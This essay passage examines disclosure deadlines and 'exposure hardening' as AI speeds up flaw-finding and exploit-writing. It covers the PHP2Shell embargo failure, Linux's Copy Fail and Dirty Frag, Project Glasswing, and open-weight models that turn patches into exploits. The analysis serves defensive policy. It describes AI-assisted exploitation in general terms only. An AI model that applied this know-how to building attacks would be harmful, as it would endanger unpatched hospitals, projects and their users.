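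| Does a good defense exist? | Usually, within weeks | Yes, but it means replacing the locks | For some viruses | No |
| How hard is it to spread? | Easy with automatic updates, slow otherwise | Very hard, since someone must visit each door | Hard, since many people need treatment | There is nothing adequate to spread |
| Who gains more from publication? | Defenders, if the vendor hears first | Unclear | Attackers, unless a treatment is likely in time | Attackers |

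Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research in India and Pakistan. Publishing it would have made each country better able to destroy the other's cities but done almost nothing for defense, because the blueprint of a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. They note that nuclear weapons can deter an attack by making retaliation possible. That may reduce the chance of war, but it protects nobody once a bomb has been launched.

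Early exposure has more mixed effects in biology. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, scientists still had no HIV vaccine decades after identifying the virus, so learning about a pathogen early doesn't guarantee protection from it. Publication may help defenders more than attackers if researchers can develop a treatment reasonably quickly. The difficulty of laboratory work also hinders attackers, but less so if the work becomes easier.

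### The timing condition

Many of these factors affect how long each side needs. Let *R* be the time that defenders take to devise a repair, *S* the time they take to spread it, and *A* the time until attackers can use the weakness, with *R* and *A* counted from the day of the notice. Defenders stay ahead if

*R* + *S* < *A*.

Figures for software give a rough idea of how demanding this is. With immediate publication, vendors took an estimated 28 days to produce a patch, and companies took about another month to install it on half of their machines. The total is 58 days, but in the honeypot data the first attack on a published flaw without a patch came after 40 days on average. Under coordinated disclosure, *R* no longer matters because the vendor writes the patch before attackers hear of the flaw. But the first attack on a flaw published together with its patch came after 16 days on average,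 so half of the machines would still be patched too late. The comparison is only approximate because the figures come from different decades, but it does show that *S* differs between users, so a notice that endangers a hospital may be safe for someone whose computer updates itself overnight.

Notice can also make *A* much shorter. A detailed description lets attackers start work at once, whereas a warning without a method may leave *A* almost as long as before. *A* should therefore be the time attackers will need after they have read the notice.

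A notice that fails the condition can still help defenders. If attackers already have the ability, *A* is zero and defenders can't get ahead, but the notice may help them catch up sooner. Its value then depends on how much it shortens the period of danger. Schneier's argument about locks works this way for professional thieves, who could already make master keys, but less well for curious tenants, who might not have learned the method for years.

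Exposure hardening depends on *A* being long. If people see an AI ability while it is weak, *A* is roughly what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, and defenders have that time even if nobody keeps a secret. Suppose a dangerous ability becomes widely available 18 months after a developer first demonstrates it, and a countermeasure takes 12 months to devise. Defenders then have six months to spread the countermeasure. If the ability becomes widely available after nine months instead, the countermeasure won't be ready. The countermeasure also has to work against the strong form of the ability, although its designers may have had only the weak form to test it on.

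## Do disclosure deadlines still work when AI finds and exploits flaws?

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from years when people found flaws and wrote exploits largely by hand. In May 2026 Himanshu Anand, who analyzes firewall security at the internet company Cloudflare, argued that language models had made both jobs so fast that the 90-day deadline was dead. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions that he thought the deadline rested on:

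1. The person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it.
2. Anyone else who finds it will take a while.
3. The vendor has a comfortable head start on the patch.
4. Once the patch is out, attackers still need days or weeks to turn it into an exploit.

If all four are false, a long embargo mostly benefits attackers who already have the flaw. Anand wants vendors to drop other work and fix a critical flaw as soon as the report arrives, and wants administrators to install patches immediately instead of waiting for a monthly maintenance window.

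### Eleven reports and a 30-minute exploit

In April Anand reported a flaw in an online store that let anyone take goods without paying. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. He also quotes someone who sorts incoming reports and says that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, near-identical reports arrive within days. Since ten other people had reported the store's flaw, Anand asks how many more found it and kept quiet.

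Anand's example of one flaw with eleven reports doesn't show how often people report the same flaw. Bug hunters often found the same flaws before AI. Herr and colleagues calculated in 2017 that about one flaw in eight was reported by at least two parties, and a store's checkout is an obvious place to look. Anand doesn't say how many flaws were reported by only one person. The store still hadn't fixed the problem when he wrote, so it seems to have needed a deadline.

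People who handle reports for Linux have seen duplicates too. In April, Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, a Linux distributor, told a security mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo period. Another participant thought everyone should treat flaws found by AI as already public. Jeremy Stanley disagreed. He argued that public AI services were slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one was like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. But he advised his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes. His objection was reasonable, though it weakens as AI gets cheaper and better.

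In his other experiment, Anand used newly published security patches for React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With a language model doing most of the work, he had a working exploit for one of the flaws in 30 minutes. This shows that a patch can now reveal a flaw very quickly. However, Anand has more than ten years of experience, the developers had published an explanation of the fixes, and his exploit only took a test application offline on his own machine, which is usually much easier than taking control of a well-protected server.

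### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

On April 29, 2026, Xint Code, a team at the security company Theori, disclosed a flaw called Copy Fail. It let an ordinary user of almost any Linux system released since 2017 take complete control of the machine. A researcher had an idea about where to look, and an AI then searched that part of the code in about an hour. Linux's developers issued a fix, and administrators could also protect their systems by switching off one component. Even so, Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail within days, according to The Decoder.

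The researcher Hyunwoo Kim immediately realized that the repair was insufficient and shared a further patch the same day. So publishing Copy Fail helped a defender find a related problem, which became known as Dirty Frag. But nine hours after Kim reported one part of Dirty Frag, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same part.

Kim followed a common practice among Linux developers, who fix a flaw in public without drawing attention to it and tell only a closed group why the fix matters. On May 7 he agreed on a five-day embargo with the distributors, the organizations that package Linux for users. An outsider published details within hours. Kim consulted the distributors and released the rest before any of them had a patch ready. Microsoft detected a limited number of attacks within a day.

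The Decoder attributes the leak to independent discovery, but according to another account, the outsider noticed Kim's public fix and worked out what it was for. If the second account is correct, the leak is mainly evidence that developers can no longer hide a security fix among ordinary changes, because AI makes it easy to check every change as it appears. Chen's report is better evidence of independent discovery, but the nine-hour gap is probably not typical, since Copy Fail had just drawn researchers' attention to that kind of flaw.

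### PHP in October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody could show a practical attack at the time. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't choose one. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

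On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported that it had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to produce a working attack based on the same underlying problem. OpenAI reported the problem separately that day, but the two reports weren't entirely independent, because Calif was working in an OpenAI program. Another security company, Wiz, reported the problem on August 24. PHP's maintainers took the problem more seriously once someone had demonstrated it, and the fix had been the foundation's top security priority since August 11.

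The embargo held for ten weeks and failed two days before the planned release. On October 20 the catalog numbers of the two flaws began circulating online, and PHP moved the release forward by a day. Half an hour later Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake, according to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026). The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in confidence, shipped it to its own users more than six hours before everyone else got it. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attacks had already begun. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo and said its own team had found no working public exploit.

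Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's program for flaws that affect several companies, sees this as an old problem. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky organized a secret fix for the system that translates website names into network addresses, and another company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. Moussouris also relays a newer kind of case from Lorenc, who said that after a researcher mentioned a PHP flaw was coming, his team found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. She concluded that giving skilled people a hint about a flaw amounts to disclosing it.

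Lorenc had a motive to stress how easy the flaws were to find, because the foundation was blaming his company for the early release. But if he is right, a warning that leaves out the method helps attackers more than it used to. Even Project Zero's early announcements, which omit technical details, could be enough to direct an AI search, at least when the product is small or the flaw is in a part that searchers would check first.

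The alarm itself caused disruption. The leaks and the broken embargo led some organizations to shut down their websites as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported on October 22, in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, that Japanese banks had gone offline. By then Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones.

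*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Censys on October 22, a day after the release, that found more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed one. Some of the 41 million may have been safe, because distributors often add a fix to an older version without changing its number, but attackers clearly still had plenty of targets.

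The difficulty of the attack held attackers back. Most of the exploit code on social media didn't work against servers with normal protections. The security company VulnCheck found a way past a major protection, but one of its directors said this was "far from trivial". SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, as of October 26, attacks had worked against decoy servers but there was no widespread exploitation. Two security companies had also retracted reports of successful attacks. But on October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls.

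Anand's 30 minutes doesn't hold for every flaw. Much of the security industry worked on PHP2Shell with AI, yet no reliable exploit for ordinary servers became public in the first five days. But nobody knew in advance that exploiting it would be so hard, so users who delayed patching were lucky.

### What does "time to exploit" measure?

People who think the old deadlines have failed often cite the average time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers. CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits "Minus Seven Days"* puts this average at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the flaw became public.

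Long-running zero-day attacks can pull an average like this below zero even if attackers are no faster at turning patches into exploits. If attackers start using nine flaws 10 days after publication and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is minus seven days, although users had ten days to patch nine of the ten flaws. The average also excludes flaws that attackers never use, which make up most of those published.

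What counts as exploitation also matters. The table gives several dates for PHP2Shell, which was patched on October 21. Two come from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log of attacks on the security company's sensors.

| Event | Date | Time from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest attempt that Amazon found in its records | October 17 | 4 days before |
| Earliest related activity on GreyNoise's sensors | October 21 | About 5 hours before |
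| Reports of success against another researcher's decoy servers | October 26 | 5 days after |
| First success against GreyNoise's sensors | October 28 | 7 days after |

PHP2Shell could accurately be described as exploited four days before the patch or a week after it. The attempts on October 17 came before the catalog numbers leaked, so some attackers had either heard about the flaws earlier or found them independently, which counts against long embargoes. The later dates matter more to an administrator deciding how quickly to install the patch, and they suggest that administrators still had a few days' grace in this case.

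Danen, of Red Hat, sensibly concluded from the negative average that companies need other defenses that block attacks on unknown flaws, since a patch can't stop an attack that happens before the patch exists. These defenses also give companies time to install patches in order of importance. The PHP case offers some support for this. According to *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, the company had a filter against the attacks running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. CrowdSec sells such filters, and a filter stops only the forms of attack it detects, but it can reach customers faster than a new version of PHP.

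### Proposals to shorten or drop the embargo

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have gone furthest. Their rules now tell people to treat any flaw found with AI as public from the start (Rudra, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, December 1, 2026). They reason that several researchers tend to find such a flaw within a single day, so an embargo only delays the repair. Researchers send the fix to public mailing lists, where other people and automated systems can test it. They send the code that triggers the flaw privately to the maintainers and leave instructions for exploiting it out of the public description. Other flaws can usually be kept secret for up to seven days.

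These rules have much the same weakness as Kim's quiet fix for Dirty Frag, since an outsider can study a public fix and work out the attack. They also do little for people who get Linux through a distributor, because the fix becomes public before the distributor has packaged it. The developers accept this risk because they think attackers will know about the flaw anyway. That's plausible for flaws that AI finds easily, but a flaw that took an expert weeks of work with AI may be harder to find again.

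The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, chose a narrower change. They ask people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public and more serious ones in private. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, supports this because secrecy makes fixing flaws harder. Developers working on a secret fix can't use their public code repository or automatic tests, or ask the community for review. That was manageable when there were few reports, but AI has made flaws easy to find while they remain hard to fix. Bressers admits that the benefits he expects from openness are speculation. Sorting by severity still makes sense, because publishing a less serious flaw early can do only limited harm, and the time saved can go to more serious ones.

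PHP shows the risk of demanding that every critical fix be immediate. Its maintainers needed 71 days to fix the flaw after Calif reported it, even though they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. A 45-day deadline would have expired on September 25, leaving every PHP site exposed to a published flaw for 26 days. A deadline might have helped much more in 2024, when the team knew about the problem but kept putting off a decision.

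Even then, the October patch was incomplete and left a flaw that PHP fixed on November 19 along with six other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that another PHP flaw had become public two days after the October release and was not due to be fixed until November. Asking the same small team to work faster could produce more partial repairs, which show attackers where to look without fully protecting users.

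### The defense of embargoes

Red Hat defends embargoes because vendors need time to develop, test and package a fix. The company's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, October 2026) argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes the same case in more detail. After a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm it, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators what to do.

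This is a good reply to the idea that every fix can be immediate, but it doesn't answer Lang's observation, from within the same company, that other people are finding the flaws during the embargo. Attackers with the same AI tools won't wait the six weeks that vendors may need to prepare a fix properly.

In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, the security veteran who writes as Space Rogue (2026) blames the people who leak. His employer, Semgrep, had less than a day's notice of a serious flaw that November and used the time to add protections to its product and draft messages to customers. Other companies then disclosed the flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. He thinks they did it for publicity. Better behavior would prevent such leaks, but it can't stop someone from finding the flaw independently.

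*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a process that OpenAI proposed in October, based on its work with PHP. Maintainers and researchers first confirm a flaw and write a patch, using AI to look for ways around it. Next, organizations that protect many users get early notice so that they can adapt the patch or prepare filters. The group then brings in governments and, once its plans are firm, more distributors and operators. After the patch is out, the group helps operators install it. Maintainers decide who gets early notice based on whom an organization protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret.

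The plan has no fixed deadline. Participants would reconsider the schedule if attackers used the flaw, if word leaked, if a public patch revealed it or if slow repairs raised the risk to users. OpenAI has asked others how long the secrecy should last and how to balance early notice against the danger of leaks. That balance is difficult because each additional organization raises the chance of a leak. If 10 organizations each have a 1% chance of leaking, independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 50 organizations it is about 40%. Under the plan, many organizations would learn of the flaw shortly before the release, the stage at which the PHP embargo failed.

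Melissa Hathaway, in an article whose abstract Schneier posted in June, emphasizes repair more than the embargo. She calls for faster fixes, large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in tools that repair flaws automatically. Such tools would help whether or not flaws can be kept secret, but they still need much development. PHP's security team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still works on every patch. Hathaway also warns about old systems that vendors no longer support, which faster patching won't protect.

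### How long should an embargo last now?

By the rough test used earlier for Project Zero, a shorter deadline helps if the share of vendors that miss it is below *p*/*k*. Here *p* is the chance that attackers already have the flaw, and *k* is how many times larger the daily damage is after publication than before. With *p* at 0.1 and *k* at 5, the limit was 2%, and Project Zero's share of about 4.5% was above it.

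Suppose AI tools raise *p* to 0.5 because many people can now find the same flaw. The limit becomes 10%, and Project Zero should shorten its deadline. But the same tools help attackers use a published flaw sooner. If *k* also rises, from 5 to 12, the limit falls to about 4% and the case for a shorter deadline disappears. These values are invented, and nobody has measured either effect well. Anand's evidence that many people find the same flaw doesn't settle how long the deadline should be, because his evidence that exploits are easy to write counts against shortening it.

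Both effects make each day saved in writing a patch more valuable. If AI can help vendors write and test reliable patches in a week, embargoes can be short without many missed deadlines. Deadlines would then still serve their original purpose of making vendors fix flaws promptly.

The period after the patch is harder to make safe. If attackers can build an exploit within hours, users are safest when the patch reaches all of them at nearly the same time. A web service can do that by updating its own servers, but PHP relies on distributors to package the new version and millions of site owners to install it. The leak forced an early release while distributors were still packaging, so they lost preparation time that the embargo was supposed to give them. For software like this, AI makes it harder to keep a flaw secret, but it also makes preparing before disclosure more valuable.

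## Have early warnings of AI hacking ability strengthened defenses?

Hacking should be the area where early exposure to AI risks most easily strengthens defenses, because vendors can patch most of the flaws that AI models find, and the models can help write the patches. If early exposure doesn't strengthen defenses here, it is unlikely to do so for dangers that nobody can patch.

### Two reasons to expect success

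Toner's case for adaptation buffers was a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI models out of malicious hands indefinitely. Toner distinguishes two possible targets for such a policy. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at a given time. Few companies can afford to build those, so a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly. Toner notes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government trying to keep people from reaching that level would have to watch more and more of them, with less and less success.

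Since hacking ability will spread anyway, Toner wants defenders to use the time before it does. They could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect, build the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Society can also lengthen this period by delaying open release or forecasting a dangerous ability sooner. Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough, because a new technique might suddenly make models that anyone can download much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might be very slow to change.

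Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the precedent of fuzzers and similar tools, which ended up helping defenders. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe language models as a real improvement on those tools, but one that builds on decades of earlier progress. They still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at risk.

The precedent is imperfect, though, because a fuzzer only detects crashes, and someone still has to work out whether a crash is exploitable and write the exploit. Newer AI models can do much of that work too, which helps attackers more than a list of crashes does. The two arguments also depend on different levels of access. Fuzzers helped defenders because any of them could download one, whereas Toner's buffer exists because companies keep their best models private for a while.

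### What people could see before April 2026

The improvement was measurable well in advance. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that in the fall of 2025 Anthropic reported the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI.

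Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks in Firefox, a browser used by hundreds of millions of people. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Claude had already found more than 500 unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software.

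Mozilla acted on this, and specialists were clearly worried. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists at least 25 names for the coming surge of software flaws, and security insiders had reportedly used one of them, "Vulnpocalypse", for months before April. But there is much less evidence that hospitals, banks or volunteer projects expanded their capacity to repair software in those months.

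Many open-source maintainers had a good reason to ignore the early signs. In 2025 the AI reports they received were "mostly slop", in Anthropic's words, meaning plausible descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. Maintainers who learned anything from these probably learned to trust AI reports less. A year later the reports were often right. Exposure hardening assumes that the weak form of a danger resembles the strong form closely enough to teach people something useful, but the early reports were mostly a nuisance.

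### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking ability, and gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits (BISI, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). About 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, when Anthropic expanded the program (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and a related program into three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

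Anthropic's approach was close to what Toner recommended. The company delayed general access, told the public what the model could do, and let defenders use it to fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

Large companies did fix many security problems. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its regular July release, which was then a record. It fixed more than 1,400 in October and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)). "Issues" may include minor ones such as bad settings, so the total isn't directly comparable to counts of software flaws. Still,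 it suggests that repair can be fast when the same organization owns the software, runs the AI and employs the engineers.

### The open-source backlog

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, and its public records show where that work got stuck. The models first produce a list of candidate flaws. One of six outside security companies then reproduces each candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other reports directly, without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on its disclosure dashboard for November 2:

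| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside company | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without review | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

About 4,100 of the confirmed flaws had therefore not reached maintainers. Some were duplicates of known flaws, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it and its partners lacked the capacity to report them. In June, when the backlog was smaller, VulnCheck asked how many of the unreported flaws attackers would discover before Anthropic reported them.

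The number of fixes is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported another 4,866 flaws that maintainers had been told about but that were not marked as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why another count is higher, at 629. The 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws are gone from the latest versions. Neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products, so VulnCheck's count isn't a fair measure of Glasswing as a whole.

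Even with the larger number, repairs are far behind reports. Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that on May 22 the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about 3. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a fix, or nearly two years if half of them need no repair.

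The assumption that many findings need no repair is realistic. Outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, but they count a flaw as real even if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Cornelißen quotes figures showing that Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By early November, the volunteers who maintain curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and were still assessing the other nine. Cornelißen's team reported 120 AI-found flaws to 15 projects after checking each one, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This sample is small and self-reported, but it suggests that carefully checked reports lead to more repairs per hour of a volunteer's time.

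In a May update quoted by longform.social, Anthropic said that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, though Anthropic pointed out that its 90-day deadline hadn't yet expired for those reports. By November it had expired for some serious flaws, but Anthropic still hadn't published them. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic gave those maintainers another 30 days and announced that from January it would shorten the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic had good reasons to be lenient with overworked volunteers, but extensions make the next deadline less credible, and more pressure can't do much when maintainers have no time left.

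Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. That same month, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away. Both could be right, if well-staffed projects like Linux are running out of easy flaws while most others have barely started on theirs.

### Did attackers gain more?

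More than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share that attackers use has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). By that figure, a newly published flaw is no more likely than before to be used in an attack.

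But if the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited holds steady, the number exploited doubles too. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. This suggests that attackers roughly kept up. If AI had mostly helped defenders find flaws that attackers would never have used, the number exploited would have stayed the same and the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. The final share for 2026 could also be higher, because attackers have had little time to exploit recently published flaws.

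Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January to August, reports a similar increase with a much smaller count. Greig (2026) gives its main numbers in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers used 141 distinct flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google attributed the rise to faster attacks on already public flaws rather than to a wave of new zero-days.

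That explanation matters for exposure hardening because it means that attackers used some of the flaws defenders had discovered. In February, an AI research agent built by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven days. AI-found flaws are also more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

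VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But successful early repairs would also keep exploitation low, so the number fits both views. It also can't measure how much harm attackers could do with Mythos, because a defender found these flaws first.

Attackers were slow to use AI to find new flaws. In May, Google stopped a mass attack that a criminal group had planned to carry out with what Google believes was the first zero-day exploit built with AI, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. But Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, still saw no increase in zero-day attacks by September. He suspects that attackers don't bother with new flaws because years-old ones still work well enough.

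On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that since September, attackers had been combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Glasswing was poorly suited to this problem because finding thousands of unknown flaws does little to protect an organization that hasn't installed last year's patches. Fast automated attacks make that neglect more dangerous.

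Patches can also cause damage. In the week before November 18, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. Hendrix and Faler cite reports suggesting that rushed patches caused them. It is still a guess that all five had the same cause, though buggy patches were a known risk before AI.

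### How long was the buffer?

The release of a comparable open-weight model reasonably marks the end of Toner's buffer. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight models with the best closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

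The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated a slightly shorter lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then compared models on simulated networks with stronger defenses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, a lag of about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi only 93 days behind on general ability, so hacking ability seems to spread somewhat more slowly than AI ability in general.

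If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the buffer that began with Glasswing in April ended in November, after about seven months, which fits Epoch's estimate well. Part of the buffer was lost earlier, because attackers can do harm without Mythos Preview's full ability. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3, released at the end of the summer, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai had held back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), a short delay compared with the time vendors need to write a patch.

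Repair uses up much of a buffer this size. The table assumes it takes 200 days, or about six and a half months. This estimate combines Project Zero's recent median of about 70 days for a patch with Kenna Security's finding that companies patched half of their machines in a month and 80% in five months.

| Stage | Flaw reported on day 1 | Flaw reported on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor releases a patch | Day 71 | Day 160 |
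| Companies have patched half of their machines | Day 101 | Day 190 |
| Companies have patched 80% | Day 221 | Day 310 |

A flaw reported on the first day of the buffer is still unpatched on more than a fifth of machines when the buffer ends, and a flaw that waits three months for review is still unpatched on nearly half. Vendors can lower these shares by using AI to write patches faster, but they can't install the patches for their customers.

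A large bank can probably beat these averages. It can hire 1,000 people, as Bank of America did, and test patches around the clock, although even JPMorgan Chase had an outage in November. A hospital usually can't beat them, because it may depend on a device maker for its patches and may be unable to take a machine out of service to install them. Anthropic concedes that flaws in software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure, can't always be resolved in 30 or 45 days. It didn't announce a program for defenders of industrial systems until October, six months after Glasswing began (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The smallest open-source projects have backlogs that would take years to clear, which is longer than any plausible buffer.

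By the timing condition, early notice worked for organizations that had access to the tools and could make repairs quickly, but most others were still exposed when the buffer ended. Kapoor and Narayanan had foreseen this. They called Glasswing important but insufficient, and asked for AI-assisted testing and bug bounties that would cover schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. They explained that governments hadn't paid for this because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas restricting one AI company needs only a decision by the executive branch.

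### What did the warning itself cause?

Exposure hardening is the claim that early exposure to a risk causes defenses to improve. Many defenses improved in 2026, but people can build a defense because they saw a danger coming, because they have a better tool, or because someone attacked them. An improvement directly supports the claim only if people made it because they saw the danger coming.

The clearest effect of early knowledge is Anthropic's decision to give defenders first use of Mythos Preview, which it made because it knew what the model could do before releasing it widely. Several governments responded to the same knowledge. In May the NCSC told organizations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, issued a call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make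 the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the call as an admission that nobody could keep these abilities from malicious users any longer. But such statements mostly pass the warning on, and they strengthened defenses only if the organizations that read them acted.

Most of the patches can be explained without the warnings. Microsoft fixed more flaws because AI found more of them, and Bank of America hired contractors to deal with flaws already on its list. Both would have needed to fix those flaws even if nobody had written about the danger of Mythos. These gains are real, and they support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that defenders benefit from powerful tools. They are weaker evidence on whether people prepare for a danger they have only heard of.

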